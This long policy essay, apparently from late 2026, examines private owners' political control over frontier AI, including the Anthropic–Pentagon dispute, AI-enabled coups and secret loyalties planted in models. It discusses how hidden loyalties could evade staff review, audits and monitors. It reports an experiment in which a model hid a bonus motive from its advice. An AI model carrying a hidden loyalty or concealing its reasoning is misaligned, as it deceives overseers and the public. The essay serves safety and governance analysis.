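The analogy between frontier developers and the East India Company fails on coercion, because the company could tax people, imprison them and send an army against them. Anthropic could not even find out what the Pentagon was doing with Claude. Distance also protected the company, since an order from London took months to arrive by sea, while Trump's order reached federal agencies the same afternoon. The company had a legal monopoly for most of its existence, whereas frontier developers compete with one another. Their power over a state is closer to that of a trusted adviser, or of a contractor that would be painful to lose.

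The comparison with the East India Company is therefore a poor forecast of where private power over AI will lead. But the company's end does show that state control may not solve the problem. When the Crown replaced the company in 1858, the people of India still had no say in who ruled them.

### When citizens agree with the owner

Anthropic's two limits are a hard case because many people outside the company share them. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two civil-liberties groups, supported the company in court in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists further supporting briefs from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. These groups are not a representative sample of the public, but they show that support for the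 limits extends beyond Anthropic's shareholders.

One reason to call the refusal a usurpation is that voters can remove a president and the legislators who decide what surveillance is lawful, but not Anthropic's founders or trustees. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Suppliers' limits are also hard to apply in practice. Terms such as "autonomous" are vague, and Fried imagines an operation that satisfies one supplier's policy while breaching another's. The most important objection is that an owner with the power to refuse may not use it well. An owner who won't help with mass surveillance today could, on the same principle, refuse tomorrow to help collect a tax that the owner dislikes.

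On the other side, refusing a task is different from taking command of it. Anthropic never told the Pentagon whom to fight, and it repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier. Judge Lin stressed that the department was free to choose any vendor. States that need private people to carry out their plans have always risked refusal, and citizens have sometimes been grateful when people refused. In 2001 the telephone company Qwest declined to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records without legal process, as a lawyer for its former chief executive later confirmed. A use can also be lawful only because the legislature has not yet addressed it. Anthropic's terms would not prevent Congress from authorising or forbidding the disputed uses.

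The legitimacy of an owner's refusal depends more on whether the state knows about it in advance, can obtain the service elsewhere, and can overrule the owner through its own lawful procedures than on popular agreement. If popular agreement decided the question, the same act would be legitimate or not depending on the latest poll. Anthropic's limits do well on all three tests, so they were closer to a check on the state than to a seizure of its authority. Musk's decision over Crimea does much worse, even if he was right about the risk of escalation, because he made it during an operation and Ukraine had no alternative service. A hidden change to a model would also fail, however many citizens approved of its purpose.

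On the D.C. Circuit majority's reading, a restriction that a supplier has announced and written into a contract counts as manipulation, just as a concealed one would. If the ruling stands, a developer that objects to some government use will know that it could lose the contract and much of its business from government contractors if it says so. It will have a reason to keep the objection quiet and build it into the model.

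## Secret loyalties and the risk of a seizure of power

A developer that hid its objections inside a model would be relying on officials not to find them. The argument's fifth premise is that an owner could shape a model without anyone noticing, or that people could notice and still fail to correct it. In the most serious version of the conclusion, an owner uses that concealment to take over a state.

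Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case for this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects are most likely to stage such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

### Why rulers need other people

Today even a dictator needs soldiers to obey, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse. Davidson explained how this limits plotters in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers believe it has already succeeded. Soldiers don't want to fight their colleagues or end up on the losing side. Plotters therefore capture a radio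 station and a few important buildings, announce that the army supports them, and benefit when nobody contradicts them. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest cannot tell what their colleagues think.

According to Forethought, there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Armies in mature democracies rarely attempt one, because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect one another to be. Plotters who succeed still need other people's cooperation afterwards. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with it.

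Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove this need for cooperation:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only that leader.
- Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve an institution while working for that person.
- A few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves, which would give them far better hackers, strategists and weapons designers than anyone trying to stop them.

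Open loyalty is mainly useful to a president, who can argue in public that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks it might be completely legal under current US law to program them that way. A company's owner has no comparable claim to command an army, so an owner who wanted the state's systems to obey him would have to keep their loyalty secret. But the owner already has exclusive access to the company's newest models, because companies use new models internally for months before releasing them.

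Exclusive access might let an owner seize power without the state's weapons. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its research and then most other work, and builds huge numbers of factories and robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive has the robots manufacture an army of tiny drones. This scenario requires machines that can run whole industries without people, which is far beyond anything that exists today.

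### What counts as a secret loyalty

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing of the loyalty. Their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose, which excludes partiality a model picked up by accident.

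An AI model's secret loyalty can be narrow or broad. A narrow loyalty affects only one kind of behaviour, and only in certain circumstances. If the loyalty were broad, the model would look for opportunities in every conversation to help whoever it was loyal to, and use its own judgment about how. Researchers have created narrow loyalties in experiments, but nobody knows whether current methods could produce a broad one.

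No deployed model is publicly known to have a secret loyalty to an owner. The closest case Kwon and colleagues give is Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions, but this does not fit the definition if, as xAI said, nobody intended it.

Kwon and colleagues call the threat serious because covert influence over a model becomes more valuable as the model takes on more work. They call it addressable because a planted loyalty has to serve somebody, so investigators know roughly what to look for, whereas a goal a model develops by accident could be almost anything. They think that customers, regulators and the press may be able to deal with a loyalty the developer has declared, but that a concealed one requires technical defences.

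### Models that favour the person they report to

A model can also favour someone without anybody planning it. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models to advise an invented company on whether to cut its spending. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was $30,000 below that target in half of the trials and $40,000 above it in the other half. The researchers told every model to be objective, and varied whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

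Cutting a research programme or postponing a marketing campaign would raise income now but reduce later profits. When the forecast fell short, the models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget on average. The models that reported to the auditor recommended cutting an extra 4.3%, which may be a reasonable response to a shortfall. That leaves 3.8 percentage points, which So and Imas attribute to the reporting relationship. They found no such effect for an equipment purchase that could not influence the bonus.

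The 3.8-point gap is weak evidence by itself, because chance could fairly easily produce a gap of that size (p = 0.065, one-sided). In a more convincing follow-up, four of the models all reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to him or to another executive. A shortfall increased the recommended cuts by 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's and by 4.2 points when it was the other executive's.

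Several of the eight models that So and Imas call "frontier" were small or old, such as Grok 3 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Five of the eight recommended significantly larger cuts when their chief executive's bonus was at stake, but the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not.

Someone who read only the advice might not have noticed the problem. In one trial, the model wrote in its reasoning that the cut would secure the bonus, and then that the bonus should not drive the decision. The advice it sent to the chief executive recommended the cut without mentioning the bonus.

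This is not a secret loyalty, because nobody planted it and it isn't tied to any particular person. Two sentences in the system prompt told the models whom they served, and changing those sentences changed the advice. In a ministry, such a model would be more likely to favour the minister than the developer's owner. The experiment is more relevant to open loyalty. If some models favour a superior's private interests even when instructed to be objective, a head of state might get more obedience from AI officials than the rules were meant to allow.

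### From a chief executive to an army

Forethought's route from a company to a state depends on four premises:

1. An executive could have a secret loyalty put into the company's AI systems without the staff noticing.
2. Those systems would pass the loyalty on to later systems that they help to build.
3. The state would adopt the later systems in critical roles, above all in its armed forces.
4. Tests would miss the loyalty at every stage.

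Suppose the chief executive of Fellmere AI, the invented company, replaces her senior engineers with AI systems that obey her. She orders these systems to make the next model secretly loyal to her, and that model helps to design the one after it. Some years later, the army buys drones that run software written by one of these models. The state would be safe if any of these steps failed.

### Whether the staff would notice

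A plot that needs dozens of engineers will probably leak. Davidson agreed with Filan that a company would fail if it told its employees about a coup and asked them to keep quiet, because employees live in the wider society and talk about remarkable things. Many of them also move to rival companies. In April 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing.

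But the number of people who would have to know may be falling. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects figures that the companies have published about their own use of AI. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that month, up from less than 1% in February.

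On Anthropic's scale, leading a piece of work is one step below full autonomy, and people still supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the 26% is not an independent measurement. Pistillo and colleagues found that people still set the general direction of research and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

People check very little of what the agents do, however. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in a thousand, staff see at most about one in a million. Pistillo and colleagues are mainly worried about AI systems that pursue goals of their own, but the same lack of review would also make an executive's secret order harder to detect. Chief executives, chief scientists and other senior figures keep the most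 important decisions. Automation may therefore replace the employees who could witness wrongdoing well before it replaces the senior people they might need to report.

The executive's own instructions could still expose the plot. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that someone who directs AI researchers has to tell them fairly plainly what to do. A company can monitor those messages more easily than it can monitor the AI systems' work. The essay acknowledges, however, that senior executives may be able to bypass this safeguard.

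An AI system ordered to put a secret loyalty into another model might refuse, but its training would have to cover this case. Forethought describes a system that follows every legal instruction, which might well comply because inserting a secret loyalty may not break any law.

The plotter would also risk discovery long after the model's release. Davidson imagines someone inventing a better test five years later and running it on a stored copy of the model.

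### Whether the loyalty would last

Training doesn't always give a model the goal its trainers intended. The LessWrong essay describes a hypothetical attacker who wants a model to favour North Korea's leader in conversations about the Korean peninsula. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments everywhere, which users would soon notice. In a similar case, researchers running an experiment trained models on insecure computer code, and the models began to claim that AI should enslave humans.

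The essay nevertheless argues that this problem probably would not stop a plotter, because in two sets of experiments the planted loyalties worked as intended and did not affect other behaviour. This is fair evidence about narrow loyalties, but a plotter would probably need a broad one, since nobody could specify years in advance what the AI should do during the coup.

The loyalty could also fail at each handover to a new generation. If each generation had a 90% chance of passing it on intact, it would have about a 59% chance of surviving five handovers. The 90% is invented because no real figure exists. A company with superhuman AI researchers might do much better.

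Filan raised a different objection, that an executive plotting to seize power would have reason to fear his own model. If it can hide its goals from everyone else, it may also be hiding some from him. Even if he were 95% sure of its loyalty, he would be taking a 5% chance of giving an AI control of the country. The heads of AI companies already have comfortable lives, so they have less reason to take that risk.

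Davidson replied that the company might have much better tests than outsiders do. He added that an executive willing to release a very capable model anyway had already accepted most of the risk. But he granted that a plotter would probably have to push the model into the armed forces faster than rival companies pushed theirs, which someone who doubted the model's loyalty would hesitate to do.

### Whether the armed forces would adopt it

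Davidson expects an army to use hundreds of specialised AI systems to control different kinds of equipment. He thinks it might be extremely hard to make them all answer to one hidden person, a technical hurdle that "might just turn out not to be doable". Contractors would also review the designs, and armed forces already look for attempts by foreign spies to tamper with their equipment.

Forethought expects competition to weaken these safeguards. A country that thinks its rival is about to field robot soldiers may deploy its own before testing them properly, and officials can easily dismiss a warning about coups as speculation. A plotter might also need only part of the force, as in Singh's argument about silent soldiers. Davidson suggests that 10% of the systems being secretly loyal could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

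So far, governments use AI widely but seldom in roles that would help someone seize power. *AI Integrity* (2026) reports that over 60% of US federal employees use AI every day. Most of them presumably use it for office work, where a disloyal model could distort a decision but could not use physical force against a parliament.

Rival developers are a further obstacle. A state can have one company's model check another's work, and a loyalty planted at one company is unlikely to exist in the others' models. If each of three developers independently had a 5% chance of supplying a disloyal model, the chance that all three models were disloyal would be 1 in 8,000. That protection disappears if one person can plant loyalties at all three companies, or if one company gets so far ahead that the others' models can't evaluate its work. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that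 one company will probably gain such a lead as AI speeds up its own development. This had not happened by the autumn of 2026, when companies were still overtaking one another.

### Whether tests would find it

Testers' ability to find a hidden objective depends heavily on what they are allowed to see. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had one team train a model to pursue a hidden objective without revealing it, and had other teams try to discover it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several of these teams succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. The objective was to exploit known errors in the scoring system used in training. It didn't serve any particular person, so the exercise is only indirect evidence about secret loyalties.

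In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box testing mostly missed a loyalty they had planted, but did somewhat better when the testers knew whom it served. Pistillo and colleagues similarly report that standard evaluations could not distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

Auditors can at least list people whom a model might serve. The LessWrong essay estimates that there are about 25 main candidates, including senior officials in a few countries and the leaders of AI companies. Adding everyone with technical access to training would bring the list to between 500 and 2,000. An auditor who tried 40 situations for each of 25 people, and repeated each one with a different name for comparison, would need 2,000 conversations. Testing 2,000 people this way would take 160,000 conversations, which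 a government could still afford. But the auditor could miss a loyalty that appears only in a situation nobody thought to try.

Kwon and colleagues see promise in examining a model's internal workings for signs that it treats one person as special, but a model may store a great deal of information about a famous owner without being loyal to him. Close monitoring after deployment could also limit a disloyal model to small, subtle acts, provided nobody had also tampered with the monitoring software.

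The people with the strongest reason to examine a model usually have the least access to it. An outside auditor sees what the company chooses to show, and a chief executive may be able to make that choice. The Pentagon can compare each new version of Claude with the last one, but the comparison doesn't show what Anthropic used in training. Forethought adds that a company with a large technical lead might be the only one with enough expertise to examine its own models.

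The fifth premise is therefore fairly strong when the loyalty is narrow and outsiders test for it without seeing the training data. It is weaker for a political slant that appears in everyday answers, since users noticed several of the changes to Grok within days. It is also weaker if the auditor has full access to the data and the company's records.

### The capabilities still missing

An owner who could hide a secret loyalty in an AI system would still be far from seizing a state. Forethought's scenarios assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and attacking computer systems. Its military scenarios also need robots or drones that can fully replace soldiers. In April 2025, Forethought described the deception that people could then train into AI systems as basic and easy to discover.

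Some of these capabilities are closer now. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI changed more minds than elite debaters. The National Security Agency has reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier developers expect AI agents to become able, between 2027 and 2028, to build their successors without human involvement. Companies that sell AI have an interest in predicting fast progress, but the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months makes the forecast harder to dismiss.

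Robots are likely to take longer, since no army has machines that could hold a capital city without human soldiers. According to the LessWrong essay, secret loyalties will probably become a serious risk within a few years, but physical control may be a long way off. The essay treats automated research as the more immediate risk, because once research is automated, a loyalty could spread from model to model for years before anyone tried to use it.

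### How likely a coup is

Davidson told Filan that the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10%, but called the number "very made up". *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to another interview with him, gives 10% over the next 30 years. He thinks a takeover by AI systems acting for themselves is about equally likely.

He thinks it fairly likely that a very small number of companies will build superintelligent AI, that their chief executives will face few effective checks, and that some of these executives will use the technology to increase their own influence a little. He cites Musk's changes to Grok as an early example. He is less sure that an executive would go as far as planting a secret loyalty before the world had put checks in place, or that the plan would then work technically. He suggests a probability of about 40% for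 each.

Multiplying 40% by 40% gives 16%, and any doubt about the earlier developments would reduce that. The result is very sensitive to the guesses, since 30% for each step would give 9% and 50% would give 25%. Davidson wondered whether 10% was too low, because a coup could come from either a president or a company. There are no past AI-enabled coups to check the estimate against, so it mainly shows that someone who has studied the question closely doesn't consider the risk negligible.

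Only part of the 10% concerns owners, because the figure also covers a president who acts openly, without a secretly loyal model. An owner could still gain a good deal without attempting a coup, for example by having a model quietly give bad advice about one merger or regulation. The advice would have to go undetected, but the scheme would not require robots, a chain of loyal successors or an army that stood aside.

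## Measures that would limit owners' political control

A measure that prevents a coup may do nothing about slanted advice on a single merger, but an imperfect measure can still help. If owners could gain political control only when five independent conditions held, each with an 80% chance, a measure that cut one of those chances to 40% would halve the overall probability, from about 33% to 16%.

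### Votes and trustees

The Council of Institutional Investors wanted SpaceX to put a time limit on its unequal voting rights, often called a sunset clause. Shares with ten votes each would then become one-vote shares after a fixed period, such as seven years. A sunset clause reduces a founder's control most when the founder owns little of the company. Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes would fall from about 61% to 13.5%. Musk would keep about 42% of SpaceX's votes and would still outvote everyone else whenever fewer than about 72% of the other shares were voted.

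A stock exchange could require sunset clauses from companies that list in future, and a legislature could require them from every company formed under its law. Without such a rule, a company that already has unequal votes will seldom adopt a time limit on them unless its founder agrees. A required time limit would take away some of founders' protection against investors who want faster releases. Founders could avoid the rule by staying private, moving the company's legal home, or keeping control through a different arrangement. A rule written for ten-vote shares, for example, might not cover the single share that gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the general votes.

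The votes would also pass to investors, who have little reason to object to a political slant that doesn't lose customers. Trustees with no financial stake might care more. Founders can set up a trust voluntarily, as Anthropic's did, and attorneys general could impose conditions on OpenAI because it began as a charity. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but an edit to a system prompt may not count as a release. To act on such edits, trustees would need the right to see them and their own technical staff to explain them, though an owner could still appoint friends as trustees.

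### Public shareholdings

Some politicians want the public to own part of the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake, held through a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund that a state owns (Hale 2026, *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*). Sam Altman has suggested 5%. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, estimate that his plan would be worth about $800 billion across six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Those six do not include SpaceX, the company where one person has the most control.

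A public stake gives the public a share of the profits, but not necessarily any control. Suppose a founder owns 40% of a company in ten-vote shares, everyone else has one-vote shares, and the company issues the state enough new one-vote shares to give it half the company. The founder's stake falls to 20%, but he still casts 71% of the votes, while the state casts 18%. The US government already holds a stake that gives it little influence. It paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of Intel and got no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Trump has said he "might" do something similar with OpenAI and Anthropic.

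The terms of a stake that Trump announced on 6 October are even less clear. He said taxpayers would receive 40% of a new shipyard in Maryland, where Anduril plans to build submarines with $3.7 billion of its own money and a Navy contract worth up to $2.9 billion. Anduril said the stake was in a new subsidiary, not in Anduril itself. Herbst found no published terms, so it is unclear whether the public would get a vote. Even with a vote in the shipyard company, the public would have no say over the software in Anduril's drones.

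Congress could insist that any public stake in AI companies come with voting shares. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government with major control over the companies would have an incentive never to let them fail. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think critics of public stakes overlook their "civic dividends". The worry for limiting owners' political control is that a treasury that receives half of a developer's profits would lose money if the government punished the developer for a politically slanted model.

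### Nationalisation

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to take the companies outright. He calls this a question of sovereignty. A few owners whom he considers thoroughly untrustworthy control a dangerous technology, they are embedding it in the security state, and they are helping to write the rules that will govern it. He complains that a bill Anthropic is promoting would let regulators block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. (California already uses similar figures to define a catastrophe, and other laws still cover smaller harms.)

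Ackerman would pay the owners nothing, unlike France, which compensated industry heavily when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. He sees the Defense Production Act as the way to nationalise the AI companies. American law makes this harder than he suggests. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and buying Anthropic alone at its offer price would cost about $1.1 trillion. In 1952 the Supreme Court also stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress.

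Nationalisation would transfer control of AI developers from private owners to a government. A president who controlled a developer could order changes to its models, as Musk can with Grok, and would also command the armed forces. Herbst quotes a September post in which Trump wrote that the only control AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Forethought objects in particular to merging the developers into one national project. No rival would be skilled enough to check that project's models for secret loyalties. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best systems, and every ministry and army unit would depend on the same systems. Forethought accepts that a single project could reduce racing between companies and better protect the weights from theft. If a state does centralise development, Forethought recommends that it partner with private companies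 rather than nationalise them, with oversight by courts, legislators and, ideally, allied countries. A state could also nationalise several developers and keep them separate, but one president might appoint all their heads.

Supporters of nationalisation can reply that voters can remove a president but not Musk. That is a serious advantage as long as elections are free and the models that officials and voters consult are not biased towards the incumbent.

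A powerful regulator raises a milder version of the same problem. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a Cabinet-level agency that would decide which advanced systems may proceed. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* warns that the agency would become politicised.

### Conflicts of interest

Conflict-of-interest rules address the second premise, motive. US criminal law bars executive-branch officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but it exempts the president and vice-president. That exemption mattered in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during a scandal and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reports that Trump made up to $15 million on his Nvidia shares the day they rebounded. This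 doesn't show why he intervened, but a rule requiring presidents to sell such shares would have ruled out that gain as a motive. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the Commerce Secretary's family affected his decisions.

Congress could bar anyone who controls an AI supplier from advising the government on what AI to buy. Under such a ban, Musk and Luckey could not lead a Pentagon technology project while their companies sell to the Pentagon. The government would lose some expert advice, and owners could still influence its decisions by sending a trusted associate or phoning an official.

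Campaign money is harder to limit. Federal law bars government contractors from donating to federal candidates, but their shareholders and executives may donate as individuals, and the Supreme Court protects independent political spending as free speech. Rules that require owners to declare or sell financial interests would not stop an owner who wants to change a model's politics out of conviction, because he has no financial interest in the result.

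### Rules for changing a model

Publishing the model specification and the system prompts would have little downside for a developer, though it would give some help to people trying to get around its safeguards. Forethought wants users always to see the specification. For military systems and for AI that does AI research, it wants several outside parties to see the full text and the public to see an edited one. A government can require this in its purchasing contracts. But a published prompt may not be the only text the model receives. Requests to Grok, for example, contained 1,240 hidden tokens. A slant from post-training also doesn't appear in any prompt.

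Joint approval goes further because other people see each change. Forethought proposes dividing development between teams, having several people review all the code, and keeping logs that others check. Suppose Fellmere AI, the invented company, required two people from different departments to sign every change to a prompt or a rating guideline. The founder could still get a change made, but two more people would know about it and the log would record their names. The rule would slow down urgent repairs, so it would need an exception for emergencies, with a review the next day. A chief executive who can fire both signers could still pressure them, or could alter something the rule doesn't cover, such as the ranking of search results.

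A digital fingerprint, called a hash, can reveal whether someone has tampered with a model after training. A program computes this short string of characters from the model's billions of weights, and changing even one weight produces a different string. If the developer, an auditor and the customer each keep a copy, any of them can check that the model in use is the one they tested. The check cannot detect a slant the model already had when the hash was made, or an instruction in the prompt.

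Besides a written commitment to impartiality, Finke and Casper suggest that developers train models to disclose their maker's interest where it is relevant, as two Claude models sometimes did. As an example of a legal duty of neutrality, they point to the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which bars designated large platforms from ranking their own services above a competitor's. Disclosure takes little effort and would help an official who asks a model how to regulate its maker. It would help less with an owner's opinions on tax or immigration, which the model might not connect with the company. People may also be swayed by a bias they recognise, as in Fisher and colleagues' experiment.

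### Buying from three suppliers

A state can reduce its dependence on one supplier by giving the same question to models from three suppliers and following the majority answer. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of being compromised, and the three risks are independent. The chance that exactly two are compromised is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, and the chance that all three are is 0.1³ = 0.1%. The chance that a majority is compromised is therefore 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single supplier.

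The protection from using three models disappears if they all share one flaw or one controlling owner. A mix of shared and independent risks may be more realistic. If there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw compromises all three models, and independent risks raise each model's total chance of being compromised to 10%, a majority is compromised about 5.8% of the time.

| Arrangement | Chance that the answer the state follows comes from compromised models |
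|---|---|
| One supplier | 10% |
| Three suppliers, independent risks | 2.8% |
| Three suppliers, half of each one's risk shared | 5.8% |
| Three suppliers, one shared flaw or owner | 10% |

The 10% figure is invented, and 2.8% overstates the danger if two compromised models serve different owners and disagree. But most leading models lean somewhat left of centre, so a majority can share a slant even when nobody has compromised them. Voting also works best for questions with a few possible answers. If three models write different briefings about a treaty, someone has to decide which two agree.

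The most serious omission is work that only one supplier does. If an agency gives translation to one company, case files to another and intelligence summaries to a third, no model checks another's work. If each model has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so splitting the work among three companies increases the agency's exposure. A vote among three models has the same gap if one company's model first chooses which intercepted messages to pass on, because the vote cannot recover a message that was left out.

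An agency can buy from three suppliers on its own authority if its budget covers three sets of fees, tests and security clearances. Forethought recommends this for military AI and adds that the manufacturers of different weapons should not all rely on one developer's models.

### Copies and open models

A state can also keep a copy of a model that the owner cannot alter or switch off, as the Pentagon in effect did with Claude. The state then has to protect the weights from foreign spies, and the owner can still seek influence when the state asks for the next version.

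Open models make such copies available to everyone. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter calling for wider use of models with downloadable weights. By 3 August more than 270 had signed. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) reports that the signatories asked for more public access to computing, money for datasets and testing tools, and no restrictions that might slow development.

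Truthout makes three objections. First, most of these models are not open source, because their makers release the weights without the complete training code or the required detail about the training data. A ministry can run such a model but cannot find out how it was shaped. Second, nobody can recall a released model, so anyone with the skill can remove its safeguards or add a hidden backdoor and pass it on. Third, running models on a large scale still takes chips and data centres from a few companies, led by Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which signed the letter.

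The second objection is strongest for models that could help someone build a weapon. For a model that summarises tax cases, I think the benefit to the state outweighs this objection, because officials can test their copy as often as they like and no owner can change it overnight. But the model's maker still decides whether to release the next version. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, therefore proposes an open research commons, funded by public and charitable money, with enough computing power to work near the frontier. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest companies, so states might still want those companies' models for their hardest tasks.

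### Auditors and whistleblowers

The fifth premise is that shaping could escape notice, and audits could make that harder. Hidden objectives are much harder to find without the training data, so Forethought wants auditors to see the data, the model's internal workings, the training code and the full history of changes to that code. If a company refuses to give outsiders this access, its own staff could carry out the deeper audit and outsiders could carry out a limited one. Governments could require audits by law or by contract. Audits would cost money and expose trade secrets to more people. An owner could also choose a lenient auditor, hand over an incomplete history, or change the model after the audit, though a fingerprint of the model taken during the audit would reveal that change.

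Employees may have evidence that an auditor never sees, such as a message from an owner asking for a change to the model. They are more likely to report it if they have a safe way to do so and can sue over retaliation. Legislators can provide both protections, though some employees might then make false accusations or leak secrets. In 2026, Utah's legislature considered a bill that included a right to sue. The bill failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

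Whistleblowing depends on human witnesses, and automation is reducing their number. Forethought suggests setting up AI systems to alert outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup. The owner's company would have to build in this alert, so outsiders would need to test that it works.

### What the rules in force require

No general federal AI law binds American developers. The nearest thing is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary, and says only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. The companies promised four layers of control:

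- internal monitoring of their models
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. The quoted text covers "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and models that hack into systems, but it does not mention political slant or instructions from owners. The auditor checks that the controls are "operating as intended", but the accord does not specify whose intention counts. If an owner intended a slant, a model that had it would be behaving as intended.

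The accord also names no common auditor or standard method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. At SpaceX, the independent committee would be made up of directors chosen by Musk's votes. According to Herbst, Musk described the arrangement as "just generally grading each other's homework". The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the companies' promise to meet regularly to set standards may raise antitrust problems.

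| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Does it cover an owner's political aims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect some whistleblowers | Only if they created a catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Same limit |
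| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Keep documentation; for the most capable models, assess and reduce systemic risks | Possibly, if the effects were large |
| Trump's order on federal purchases of language models | In force | Do not deliberately build in partisan judgments | Yes, but only for models that agencies buy, and with exceptions |

The state laws mainly concern disasters. California protects employees who handle critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. An engineer whose boss told her to make a model favor one political party would probably not be protected. According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois requires safety audits, and California passed laws in October to create a process for validating AI auditors.

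The EU's AI Act requires developers to document how they selected and filtered their training data and what their model is designed to optimise, and the EU's AI Office can ask for the documents. Developers of the most capable models must also assess systemic risks, including harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A voluntary code that explains these duties lists the manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers as one such risk. An owner who used a model to mislead millions of voters might therefore break the law, while one who slightly tilted its answers on taxes probably would not. The Act also exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes, which are some of the uses most relevant to owners' political control.

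American consumer law might also limit hidden political slant in AI models. A company that advertises a model as politically neutral but secretly slants it could be deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deception. In October the commission demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, privacy and safeguards, according to Herbst. Its chairman also helps to lead the president's new Super Intelligence Force, so the commission may be an unreliable check on an owner the president likes.

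The administration reviews some frontier models before release, but outsiders cannot check the procedure. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration was keeping the review framework private in August. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, asked for the framework to be published, arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government as well as the companies.

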